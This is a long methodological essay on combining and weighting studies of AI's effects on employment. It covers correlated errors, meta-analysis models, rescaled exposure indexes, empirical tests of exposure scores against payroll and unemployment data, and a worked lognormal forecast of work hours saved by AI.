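Averaging more estimates reduces only the part of the error that is independent across them. If ten estimates are unbiased and each has a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has a typical error of 3.2 points when their errors are independent and 7.4 points when each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Averaging just two independent estimates would do slightly better than the correlated ten.

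Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods. This problem is especially bad in the jobs literature, because several later studies reused the expert judgements from 2013, along with any mistakes in them.

Some averages in this literature combine estimates of the same quantity. Henseke and colleagues had nine AI models rate the same work activities against the same definition of exposure, so averaging the ratings makes sense, even if the models share some errors.

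The five growth estimates also come fairly close to measuring the same thing. All five concern extra TFP growth in the United States, and their average is 0.35 percentage points a year. But two are scenarios from one OECD study, and most use the same exposure scores or the same cost study, so the average contains much less information than an average of five independent estimates would.

### When the targets differ

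Shared errors make an average less accurate than it looks. When studies measure different quantities, the average may not be an estimate of the quantity one cares about at all. Let *Tᵢ* be the true value of the quantity that study *i* measures, and let *T* be the value that the reader wants to know. If each study has an independent error with standard deviation *σ*, then

estimate *i* = *Tᵢ* + error

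expected squared error of the average = (average of the *Tᵢ* − *T*)² + *σ*²/*n*

Adding studies shrinks the second term and leaves the first as it is.

Suppose machines could fully automate 10% of jobs and could do most of the tasks in 45% of jobs. Half of the studies estimate the first share and half estimate the second, each with a standard error of 8 points. A reader wants to know the first share. With two studies, the expected average is 27.5%, with a 95% margin of error of 11 points either way. With a hundred studies, the expected average is still 27.5%, but the margin is 1.6 points. The smaller margin makes the reader much more confident in the average, even though it is still 17.5 points too high.

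The average also depends on how many researchers chose each question. If eight in ten studies had measured the share of mostly automatable jobs, the average would be about 38%, though nothing about AI or the labour market would have changed.

### Cut-offs and copies

Averaging the headline figures of two studies could be misleading even if both measure the same thing, when each figure is the share of jobs that score above a threshold. Suppose an economy has four occupations with equal numbers of workers, and two studies score them as follows.

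| | Study A | Study B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Drivers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Nurses | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Programmers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of jobs above 0.7 | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The average of the two headline figures is 37.5%, but averaging the scores first and then counting the jobs above 0.7 gives 0%. Averaging the scores first can also give the higher figure. If study B had scored clerks and drivers at 0.6 and programmers at 0.1, its headline figure would be 0% and the average of the two headline figures would be 25%, but 50% of jobs would have an average score above 0.7.

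This happens because counting the jobs above a cut-off ignores how far each job's score is from the cut-off. Averaging the scores moves disputed occupations towards the middle, much as the regression did in the dispute over the 47% and 9% estimates.

In the 2023 exposure scores, for example, an occupation's beta is exactly the average of its alpha and zeta. In the human ratings, the shares of occupations with at least 50% exposure under alpha and zeta average 24.8%, but the share under beta is 21.6%. The difference is small here, but it arises even though the raters, tasks and cut-off are the same.

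Averaging also counts some evidence more than once. If we ignore the fact that they cover different countries, the 47%, the 9%, the OECD's 14% and the 15% that Dengler and Matthes found for Germany average 21%. Three of these four figures rely on the judgements from the Oxford workshop, so those judgements get three-quarters of the weight. Averaging those three first, and then averaging the result with the German figure, gives 19%. This removes the repetition, but the figures still measure different things.

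The same problem is growing with the 2023 exposure scores because, as Lund and colleagues find, newer measures of exposure get much less attention outside the field. Ten new papers that use the 2023 scores would therefore add little evidence about what AI can do, even if their conclusions about wages or inequality differed widely.

### What a meta-analysis averages

Medical trials differ in their patients, doses and methods, so the true effects they measure differ too. Statisticians have long combined such trials using meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of the results of separate studies. Lin, Tong and colleagues (2020) compare three sets of assumptions for meta-analysis, which have confusingly similar names, in *Fixed-effects model*.

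| Model | True values behind the studies | What the average estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect | All equal | The one true value |
| Fixed effects | Different, with no assumption about how | An average over the studies at hand |
| Random effects | Different, drawn from one distribution | The mean of that distribution |

The common-effect model weights each study by 1/*σᵢ*², where *σᵢ* is its standard error, so precise studies count for more. The random-effects model uses 1/(*σᵢ*² + *τ*²), where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true values across studies. If the true values differ a lot, *τ* is large and every study gets nearly the same weight. A random-effects analysis of the 47% and 9% estimates would give about 28%, unless one study were extremely imprecise.

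That number would estimate the mean of a hypothetical distribution of true values, from which the two studies supplied two draws. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, warn that people often misread this mean as "the overall effect". They compare eight real trials that agreed closely with 80 invented ones that varied widely. Both sets gave the same mean and standard error, but a doctor should draw very different conclusions from them. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* adds that the confidence interval shows how precisely we know the mean, not how much the true effects vary.

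Higgins and colleagues prefer to predict the true effect in a new, similar study. That is useful to a doctor, whose next patients may resemble those in a new trial. The same method applied to automation figures would at best indicate what the next study is likely to find, which is of little use to someone who wants to know what will happen to jobs.

Using the random-effects model also requires judging that the true values are exchangeable, meaning that nobody can tell in advance which studies should have the higher ones. Automation figures often aren't exchangeable. Eloundou and colleagues defined their measures so that alpha can't exceed beta and beta can't exceed zeta. Similarly, a figure for partly automatable jobs has to be at least as high as one for fully automatable jobs. Higgins and colleagues say that exchangeability is inappropriate when researchers believe that particular known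 differences matter, but they allow a weaker version in which the studies are exchangeable after accounting for those differences.

Even where the assumption is reasonable, there may be too few studies to estimate *τ*. Lin and colleagues cite a survey of 22,453 medical meta-analyses, which included a median of three studies each.

In *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018) defend averaging estimates when the true effects differ. They argue that the weighted average is a legitimate estimate for the studies' combined population. It doesn't require equal effects, so researchers should decide whether to average by asking whether the result answers a relevant question, not by testing whether the effects are equal.

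Rice, Lumley and Higgins (2025) applied this in a talk of the same title, using 18 studies of pain after kidney biopsies. The share of patients who reported pain ranged from 0.3% to 21%. Five standard ways of combining the figures gave answers from 0.8% to 9.6%, because the researchers had not yet decided what they wanted to estimate. They then chose to estimate the overall rate among people like those in the studies, which was the number of patients with pain divided by the number of patients, or 4.3%. This average describes a definite group of people, but it leaves out the variation between studies, whose rates had a weighted standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

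Rice and colleagues suggest asking what one would estimate if one could pool the data. By that test, Arntz and colleagues' 9% is a meaningful average of 21 OECD countries, because they used the same survey, formula and cut-off in each. The 28% fails the test because pooling the American data behind the two studies would include the same workers twice. A bookkeeper would appear once with her occupation's score of 0.98 and again with the lower score predicted from her survey answers, and there would be no larger population for the average to describe.

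Weighting by precision would not help either. Frey and Osborne's employment figures cover nearly all US jobs, so they have almost no sampling error, and a precision-weighted average would be close to 47%. But a standard error based on sample size leaves out the main uncertainty in that figure, which comes from the 70 labels and the choice of classifier. Rice and colleagues' argument depends on the studies having similar aims and designs and no important flaws, and these estimates are far from meeting those conditions.

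Not all statisticians accept the defence, even in medicine. A reply on Andrew Gelman's blog, *What am I missing and what will this paper likely lead researchers* (2017), argues that people try to interpret varying effects as fixed because they want to avoid informative priors, which are explicit assumptions about how much effects are likely to vary. The criticism seems stronger for automation figures than for trials, because much of the variation in automation figures has known causes. A forecaster who knows that one study used yes/no labels and another used percentages can account for that difference instead of treating it as unexplained.

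### Indexes of rescaled scores

Another way to combine studies is to average each occupation's scores after putting them on a common scale. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and called the average the "Mean Normalised Measure". They describe it as covering five measures, although their tables list seven.

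The estimates in the average are very different. They include Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the 2023 exposure scores, and Michael Webb's score, which compares verbs and nouns in AI patent titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease", with the wording of O*NET tasks. They also include the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which combines expert assessments of progress in areas such as image recognition with crowd workers' opinions about which human abilities that progress relates to.

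These measures differ even on whether AI affects low-paid or high-paid work more. Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, the AIOE measure has one of 0.54, and the combined index has one of 0.30. Five of the seven individual measures are positively correlated with wages and two negatively, so the combined index's correlation partly depends on which measures the researchers included. Leaving out some of the newer ones could turn it negative.

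Data entry keyers are the most exposed occupation on the combined index, at 0.76. Atmospheric and space scientists and credit analysts follow at 0.75, then computer programmers and dispatchers at 0.73. The list includes both routine clerical work and advanced science because the index combines older measures, which emphasise routine work, with newer ones that emphasise analysis.

Measures are usually rescaled by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest, so the top occupation gets a 1 whatever its original score was. Frey and Osborne's highest score, 0.99, and the highest score on another of the seven measures, 0.64, would both become 1. A score of 0.76 for data entry keyers therefore does not mean that AI could do 76% of their tasks, or that there is a 76% chance that AI could do the job.

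This kind of rescaling also hides progress in AI. If three occupations have exposure scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the rescaled scores are 0, 0.33 and 1, and they stay the same if AI improves and every original score doubles. A share of jobs above 0.5 on such an index would therefore show how workers are distributed between the least and most exposed occupations, not how much of their work AI could do.

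Rescaling does not give the measures equal influence either. If two measures both run from 0 to 1, but one has most of its scores near the ends and the other has most near the middle, the first will affect the ranking more because its differences between occupations are larger. Most of Frey and Osborne's scores are near the ends, so they may count for more in the combined ranking than intended.

The same five researchers later wrote *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief for the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work. A footnote explains that rescaling is meant to compare how the measures rank occupations, and does not make them equivalent or interchangeable. The brief also states that nobody should use exposure scores to forecast job losses. That is a fair description of the index, but a single number between 0 and 1 is easy to mistake for a percentage.

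How good the ranking is depends on whether the measures provide separate evidence. Rai compared three of them across 773 occupations. AIOE and the GPT-4 version of the 2023 scores had a correlation of 0.86. Their correlations with an index of the cognitive abilities that jobs require were 0.85 for AIOE and 0.70 for the GPT-4 scores. By both measures, more exposed occupations paid more, but the relationship reversed after Rai controlled for cognitive content. Webb's patent score was almost unrelated to the other two (0.03 and −0.03) and only weakly related to cognitive content (0.13).

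If the three measures have equal variance, these correlations imply that their average would have a correlation of 0.87 with AIOE, 0.84 with the 2023 scores and only 0.46 with the patent score. Its correlation with cognitive ability would be 0.77. The average would therefore mostly follow AIOE and the 2023 scores, which resemble each other, even though it appears to balance three kinds of evidence.

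That resemblance doesn't prove that the measures are wrong. Language models do cognitive work, so good measures of exposure should correlate with how cognitive a job is and with each other. But two measures that captured only how much office work a job involves would show the same correlations. The patent score can't show which explanation is right, because its validity is also untested, as Rai notes. Mouchel and colleagues argue more generally that researchers have to show that an exposure score is valid rather than assume it.

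The combined index is therefore most useful for comparing broad groups on which most measures agree. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that business and financial, computer and mathematical, sales, and office support occupations rank as the most exposed overall. The index is much less reliable for comparing a dispatcher with a credit analyst, because changing one component could reverse their order.

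Researchers can also use several measures without averaging them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a study of AI exposure and working conditions, puts AIOE and the 2023 scores on a common scale but analyses them separately, noting that the common scale does not make them cover the same technology. Readers can then see whether a finding holds for both measures. If it holds for only one, an average would hide the disagreement by showing a moderate effect that neither measure supports.

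## Which measures have predicted what happened to employment?

Exposure measures disagree, and finding out which is right requires comparing them with what later happened to the jobs.

A fair test needs outcomes by occupation, such as employment growth or unemployment, and a score that researchers fixed before those outcomes occurred, so that they couldn't fit it to them. It also needs a baseline prediction from things already known about the occupation, such as its skill and education requirements and the region where its workers live. Construction workers often lose their jobs in winter and accountants rarely do, so any score that separates manual from office work will predict some of the differences in unemployment, even if it has nothing to do with AI. The test should therefore measure how much the score adds to the baseline. Researchers usually do this with R², the share of the variation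 in outcomes that a model accounts for.

### The 47% study and five years of employment growth

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, tested whether US employment had grown more slowly in occupations with higher Frey and Osborne scores. They calculated the change in employment in 701 of the 702 occupations between 2013, when the 47% estimate appeared, and 2018. They didn't test whether 47% of jobs had disappeared, because Frey and Osborne had estimated only what was technically possible.

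Employment tended to grow more slowly in occupations with higher scores, but the scores accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in growth. The regression implies growth of 13.0% for an occupation with a score of 0 and 6.4% for one with a score of 1. Occupations above the 0.7 cut-off, which was used for the headline, grew by 7.4% on average and the others by 10.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Dividing occupations at this cut-off accounted for 1.2% of the variation, half as much as the scores themselves.

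The baseline sorted jobs into four groups by whether the work is routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive, as economists have done since the work of Autor, Levy and Murnane in 2003. These groups alone accounted for 8.2% of the variation. Adding Frey and Osborne's scores raised this to 8.4%, and the estimated effect of the score shrank from −6.6 points to −2.7 (standard error 2.9). Employment in routine cognitive jobs, such as office and sales work, grew by about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%.

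A forecaster in 2013 who already knew the four groups would have gained almost nothing from the scores. This doesn't prove that the scores are useless. The margin of error runs from about −8 to +3 points, and five years is short for a study whose time frame was "perhaps a decade or two". The four groups already account for whatever the scores got right about routine work.

Manual work is a likely reason. Frey and Osborne treated dexterity as a bottleneck to automation, yet Coelli and Borland found that occupations needing more manual dexterity tended to get higher automation scores. Personal care aides were rated high-risk, but their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018.

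### Unemployment records and a fitted combination

An occupation can grow while many of its workers lose their jobs, if employers replace them with people who have different skills. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used records of unemployment benefits. Every month, each US state counts the people receiving benefits by their most recent occupation, in broad groups such as construction or computer and mathematical work. The researchers divided the number of recipients in a group by the total number of recipients and employed workers in that group, and called the result "unemployment risk". If 4,000 people from a group receive benefits and 96,000 are employed, the risk is 4%.

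Their data run from 2010 to 2020 and contain 140,274 combinations of occupation group, state and month. They compared these with a dozen scores, including Frey and Osborne's, Arntz and colleagues', Webb's patent scores and the 2023 exposure scores. Individually, the scores explained little of the variation in unemployment risk. Arntz and colleagues' explained the most, at 10.7%, while Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%.

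The scores did much better together. The baseline, which included education, skills, state, year and month, accounted for 57.4% of the variation, and adding all the scores raised this to 75.5%.

The method was LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets unhelpful ones to zero. For standardised scores *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, it predicts the logarithm of unemployment risk as

*b₀* + *b₁x₁* + *b₂x₂* + …

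and chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values.

The regression uses every score to predict the same outcome, and it estimates each score's weight from the data. One score can be a probability and another a share of tasks, because the weights convert both into unemployment risk. Anyone can then check the prediction against the records. Averaging 47% and 9% gives 28%, which can't be checked because it doesn't predict any particular outcome.

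Fitted weights can also be negative. In the full model, Frey and Osborne's score has a weight of −0.31, so if two occupation groups are otherwise alike, the model predicts less unemployment for the one scored as more automatable. In Frank, Ahn and Moro's 2023 preprint, adding only Frey and Osborne's score to the baseline, with a weight of −0.58, raised R² from 57.9% to 69.0%, about three-fifths of the gain from adding all the scores. Adding only Arntz and colleagues' score, the best predictor by itself, raised R² by less than one percentage point.

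So a score meant to identify jobs at risk improves the prediction mainly when the model associates higher scores with lower risk. This is acceptable for prediction alone, but it only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that technology contributes to unemployment.

### Would the fitted weights work elsewhere?

The dozen or so weights are hard to estimate even with 140,274 records, because the scores describe occupations and the records distinguish only about 22 occupation groups. The full model has a dozen exposure scores, the share of graduates and ten measures of skill, so it has more variables than there are groups.

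If there were only three occupations, two random scores and a constant could nearly always reproduce their unemployment rates exactly. With 22 groups, 21 unrelated scores and a constant could do the same. The LASSO penalty limits this, and the skill measures change a little from year to year, but unless the scores vary a lot between states, the full model probably comes close to giving each group its own average unemployment risk. Much of the 18-point gain may therefore reflect lasting differences between groups, such as construction and office work, that the baseline missed.

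Frank, Ahn and Moro tested their model on data they had held back. They divided the records into ten parts, predicted each part from the other nine, and repeated this ten times, and the gain remained. But if they divided the records at random, a model predicting unemployment among Ohio's construction workers in May 2014 would have been fitted to the figures for April and June. Leaving out whole occupation groups, or fitting the weights on 2010–15 and predicting 2016–20, would be a harder test, but their article describes neither.

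They also applied every score to the whole period, regardless of when it was published, so not all the scores were fixed in advance. The 2023 exposure scores describe language models that didn't exist in any of the years covered, so a correlation between those scores and unemployment in 2012 can't be an effect of language models. Including the 2023 scores didn't increase the gain, which was 18.3 points in the preprint without them and 18.1 in the published version with them.

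The weights also seem to change over time. A measure of how much an occupation uses computers became a better predictor of unemployment risk until 2016 and a worse one afterwards. In 2020 the relationship turned negative, perhaps because people with computer jobs could work from home. The study shows that several scores together describe unemployment in the 2010s better than one does, but it doesn't provide weights for the 2020s.

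### Young workers since 2022

The best-known evidence from the language-model period comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups using the 2023 exposure scores, which researchers produced only a few months into the period.

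Total employment shows little effect. It grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap.

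The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, while the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Someone who never gets a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so even a perfect exposure score could fail when tested against unemployment claims.

Claude's usage records separate automation from assistance. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues put automation, assistance and total use in one regression, only automation predicted a significant fall in employment for the youngest group. An increase of one standard deviation in automation went with 10% lower employment. This is useful for forecasters because exposure scores usually don't separate the two. But the usage data date from 2025, more than two years after the start of the period, so this isn't a test of a score fixed in advance.

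The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in them rose by 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, doubt that AI was the main cause. They extended the unemployment records to October 2025 and found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and then levelled off. In their model without interest rates, exposure has a large and significant effect after ChatGPT's launch, but the post-launch terms add less than 0.001 to R² once the effect of exposure can vary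 with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. They found similar patterns with several other exposure scores, including one based on Claude's usage.

They also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, because recent graduates often don't appear in benefit records. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release.

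The two groups of researchers disagree about interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how sensitive each occupation had been to interest rates before 2020, and their estimate for young workers barely changed. They concede that this measure mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues used a control that could remove a real effect of AI from their estimate, because rates rose steeply only once in the period studied, at nearly the same time as ChatGPT's launch. The strongest argument against interest rates as the whole explanation is that the gap for young workers kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

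### Tests that found little or nothing

*AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), a study for the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, used five measures of exposure to AI. By its main measure, the AIOE index, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points between 2022 and early 2025 for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points for the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were not leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations at unusual rates.

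The other four measures gave broadly the same result, with two small exceptions. Unemployment among the most exposed workers rose by about 0.2 percentage points relative to everyone else when exposure was measured with the GPT-4 version of the 2023 scores, and by about 0.3 points with another index rated by a language model. Eckhardt and Goldschlag did not control for education, though, and exposed workers are much more likely to have degrees, so their test could just as easily hide a real effect as show a false one.

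In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to administrative records, so they could study people who use AI instead of people whose jobs look exposed. According to Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, the second wave of Danish data shows nearly universal use in workplaces that support it, but no measurable effect on earnings. Users and non-users earned different wages, but they already did before ChatGPT. An American study that linked surveys of AI use to official data found small wage gains and no fall in employment or job openings in exposed occupations. Neither result rules out the pattern in the payroll data, because earnings records of employed people contain little information about applicants who weren't hired.

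Anthropic compared its measure of observed exposure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Occupations with higher observed exposure have lower projected growth, but the 2023 scores alone show no such relationship. The relationship is weak, with projected growth 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. At that rate, projected growth for computer programmers, who have 75% observed exposure, would be about 4.5 points lower than for an occupation with none.

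This slightly favours usage data. Projections are themselves forecasts, made by analysts who read the same news about programmers as everyone else, so the measure might match their opinions without being any better at predicting employment. When Anthropic looked at outcomes, it found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, and only suggestive evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of younger ones.

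### How much depends on the measure?

The choice of score often matters less than the choice of controls, data or age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues varied all of these in their payroll study, so their effects can be compared. Except in the first row, the figures below are the change in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus the change in the least exposed fifth.

| What varies | Workers and period | Results |
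|---|---|---|
| Exposure score (five alternatives) | Ages 22–25, from November 2022; change in the most exposed fifth alone | −10% to −13% |
| Controls | Ages 22–25, to June 2026 | −18 points with none, −15 with remote work, −9 with education, −8 with education, remote work and interest rates |
| Age group | No controls, to June 2026 | −18 points at 22–25, −5 at 26–30, 0 at 35–40 |
| Data | Ages 22–25, 2022 to 2024 | −13 points in the payroll data, −2 in a national survey |

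The scores agree here because the most and least exposed fifths differ mainly in whether people work at desks. They also differ in education. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so a regression that controls for education relies on smaller differences, where the scores disagree more. With all three controls, the estimate of −8 points is no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that education may be the channel through which AI affects jobs, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect.

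The national survey, the American Community Survey, gives an estimate of −2 points, which is also compatible with no effect. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gap is −23 points in the payroll data and −21 in the survey. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Changes in the survey's population weights may explain some of this disagreement. But the payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% shortfall doesn't necessarily generalize to all young Americans.

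The choice of score mattered more when Yin and colleagues changed the AI rater and when Yin and Ogut reweighted Claude's usage data. Equitable Growth notes that studies based on exposure scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, partly because they look at different outcomes.

### Weights for a forecaster

Forecasters often weight sources by their past accuracy, which requires several measures with a record on the same outcome. The only study here that fits many measures in one model is Frank, Ahn and Moro's, and its data end before language models. Using its weights to forecast 2030 would mean treating a high Frey and Osborne score as good news for workers, only because that improved the fit to data from the 2010s.

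The headline shares should get no weight as forecasts of job losses. Employment in the occupations that made up the 47% estimate grew by about 7% in the five years after it appeared, and no later study has shown that the share of jobs exposed predicts the share lost.

The scores deserve some weight in ranking occupations, especially by how many young people employers will hire. I would weight the recent task-based scores equally, since we have no record of which is best, and count them together as roughly one source, since they mostly agree for the same reason. I would count data on automated use separately. Total use of Claude was also associated with falling employment among young workers, but only automation still predicted a significant fall when both were in the same regression. I would give the automation data modest weight until someone tests them on later hiring.

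To convert a ranking into a number of jobs, a forecaster should start with the growth expected from an occupation's past trend and its education and skill requirements, then make a small adjustment for exposure. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the payroll sample, so if older workers are unaffected, an 18-point gap among these workers lowers total employment in the most exposed occupations by at most 1.8 points relative to the least exposed. The estimate of −8 points implies a reduction of at most 0.8 points. The adjustment for the three and a half years to mid-2026 would therefore be about 1 or 2 points, or perhaps close to zero if the national survey is right. AI was much less capable for most of that period than it is now, so the effect over the next few years could be considerably larger.

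## How can studies of different things feed one forecast?

An adjustment based on what happened to exposed jobs between 2022 and 2026 is a poor guide to years when AI will be more capable. For those years, a forecaster needs studies of what AI could do, how widely people use it and how much time it saves, even though none of them measures the outcome she wants. She can write that outcome as a product of several quantities and use each study to estimate only the quantity it measures, rather than averaging the studies' headline results.

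### One outcome and its inputs

The outcome has to be something that anyone can look up on a stated date. AI's effect on employment doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI. The time AI saves comes closer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly series in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's public database, gives the share of work hours that employed Americans aged 18 to 64 saved by using generative AI. The underlying survey asks people who used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. A forecaster can define her target as the value FRED publishes for the second quarter of 2030.

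That definition is subject to the survey's errors. People report their own time savings, in brackets that run from less than one hour to more than four. An earlier study of the same kind, the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, could only narrow the share of work hours assisted by AI to between 1.3% and 5.4%. Surveys can also end, so the Manifold prediction market question *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* lets an expert panel choose a similar study if necessary.

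The outcome is the product of three inputs:

share of hours saved = exposed share × adopted share × time saved

The exposed share is the part of all work that AI could speed up. The adopted share is the part of exposed work for which people use AI. Time saved is the reduction in hours on that work.

Most of the headline figures can inform one part of the forecast. The 2023 exposure scores and their later re-ratings inform the exposed share. McKinsey's 57% of work hours does too, once the forecaster subtracts the 13 points that depend on robots and keeps in mind that McKinsey counted hours machines could take over, not hours they could shorten. Surveys of AI use inform the adopted share, and the experiments with programmers, writers and customer service agents inform the time saved. Frey and Osborne's 47% doesn't fit this forecast because it concerns jobs that machines could do entirely, though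 it could inform a separate forecast of how many jobs disappear.

Some studies fit in two places in a forecast, and a forecaster who uses them carelessly will count the same thing twice. The main risk comes from exposure scores built from usage logs. Yin and Ogut showed that these scores already reflect who uses the platform, so multiplying one by an adoption rate counts adoption twice. The same is true of hybrid scores such as Anthropic's observed exposure. A similar problem arises with the 23% of vision tasks that were worth automating in 2024. Firms that adopt AI have presumably already considered its cost, so multiplying the adoption rate by the 23% would count cost twice.

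Customer service agents who resolve 14% more cases per hour spend 12% less time on each (1 − 1/1.14), and this product uses the 12% time saving.

Writing estimates in this form also shows where they disagree, which an average of the final figures would hide. *AI Economics* (2026) puts Acemoglu's growth estimate and one from Anthropic into the same formula and finds nearly identical figures for how much work is exposed and for labour's share of income. The gap comes from how much faster AI makes each task. The largest difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's was in exposure.

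### A worked example

Each input gets a range instead of a single number.

- **Exposed share, 14% to 51%.** This is the spread that Northwestern University reports for the average job's tasks, depending on which AI model does the rating. The numbers come from research, but treating them as the ends of a probability interval is illustrative, and so is the assumption that tasks take equal time.
- **Adopted share, 10% to 50%.** This range is illustrative, though it resembles current use. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least 20% of workers use AI on more than 40% of job tasks, but at least half do so on less than 3% of them.
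- **Time saved, 15% to 40%.** This range is also illustrative. It roughly follows the experiments, from customer service at the low end to short writing tasks at the high end.

Suppose the three ranges have equal coverage, meaning that the true value has the same chance of lying inside each of them, say 90%. Suppose also that the inputs are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow bell curves. The lognormal suits quantities that one multiplies, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. (It allows shares above 100%, but with these ranges the chance is about one in a thousand or less.)

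The centre of a lognormal range is the square root of the product of its low and high ends. For the exposed share that is √(0.14 × 0.51), or 26.7%. The other two centres are 22.4% and 24.5%, and the three multiply to about 1.5% of work hours.

The width comes from the ratio of each high end to its low end. Let *w* be the natural logarithm of that ratio. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the *w* of the product is

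√(1.29² + 1.61² + 0.98²) = 2.29

and the high end of the result is e^2.29, or 9.8, times the low end.

| Input | Range | Centre | High end ÷ low end | *w* | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 14–51% | 27% | 3.6 | 1.29 | 32% |
| Adopted share | 10–50% | 22% | 5.0 | 1.61 | 50% |
| Time saved | 15–40% | 24% | 2.7 | 0.98 | 18% |
| Hours saved | 0.5–4.6% | 1.5% | 9.8 | 2.29 | 100% |

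Multiplying all the low ends gives 0.2%, and multiplying all the high ends gives 10.2%. That range is far too wide. If the three inputs are independent and each has a 90% chance of lying within its own range, the product has about a 99.5% chance of lying between 0.2% and 10.2%, because the inputs will rarely all be at the same extreme.

A forecaster can use the variance shares to see where better evidence would help most. If researchers knew the exposed share exactly, the ratio of the high end of the result to the low end would fall from 9.8 to 6.6. If they knew the adopted share exactly instead, it would fall to 5.1. Adoption therefore matters more in this example, although most of the published argument is about exposure.

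The same arithmetic applies to Aghion and Bunel's estimates. They took ranges from the literature for three of their four inputs: 18.5% to 68% for exposure, 23% to 80% for the profitable share and 27% to 40% for labour savings. Those lows and highs produce their estimates of 0.07 and 1.24 points a year. Treating the inputs as independent lognormal ranges gives a central estimate of about 0.28 points, with a range of 0.11 to 0.72. They describe 0.68 as their median estimate, but it is close to the top of that range because they took a high value for exposure and the highest value for labour savings.

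### When the inputs move together

The three inputs are probably not independent, because a more capable model can do more tasks and more people will find it worth using. If exposure and adoption tend to be high in the same futures, extreme results become more likely. A forecaster can allow for this by adding 2*r* × 1.29 × 1.61 under the square root, where *r* is the correlation between the logarithms of exposure and adoption.

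| Correlation of exposure and adoption | Range for hours saved |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.6–3.6% |
| 0 | 0.5–4.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.4–5.7% |
| 1 | 0.3–6.8% |

The centre of the range is 1.5% in every row, but large results pull the mean up from 1.9% with no correlation to 2.1% with a correlation of 0.5. The range would be as wide as 0.2% to 10.2% only if all three inputs were perfectly correlated.

The case in the first row is a real possibility because part of the spread in exposure estimates comes from how generously raters apply the label. A generous rater includes borderline tasks, where fewer people use AI and it saves less time, so a higher exposed share would go with lower values of the other two inputs.

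It is hard to tell which effect is stronger. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that exposure scores correlate positively with adoption but explain only about half of the variation across workers. That correlation is across workers in one year, while the table needs a correlation across possible futures.

Multiplying average exposure by average adoption understates AI use when the more exposed work also has higher adoption. Suppose half of all work is office work, with 50% of it exposed and AI in use on 40% of the exposed part. The other half is manual, with 4% exposed and AI in use on 5% of that part. AI then assists 10.1% of all work, but multiplying the average exposure of 27% by the average adoption rate of 22.5% gives only 6.1%. The forecaster has to weight adoption by exposure or calculate each group separately before adding them up.

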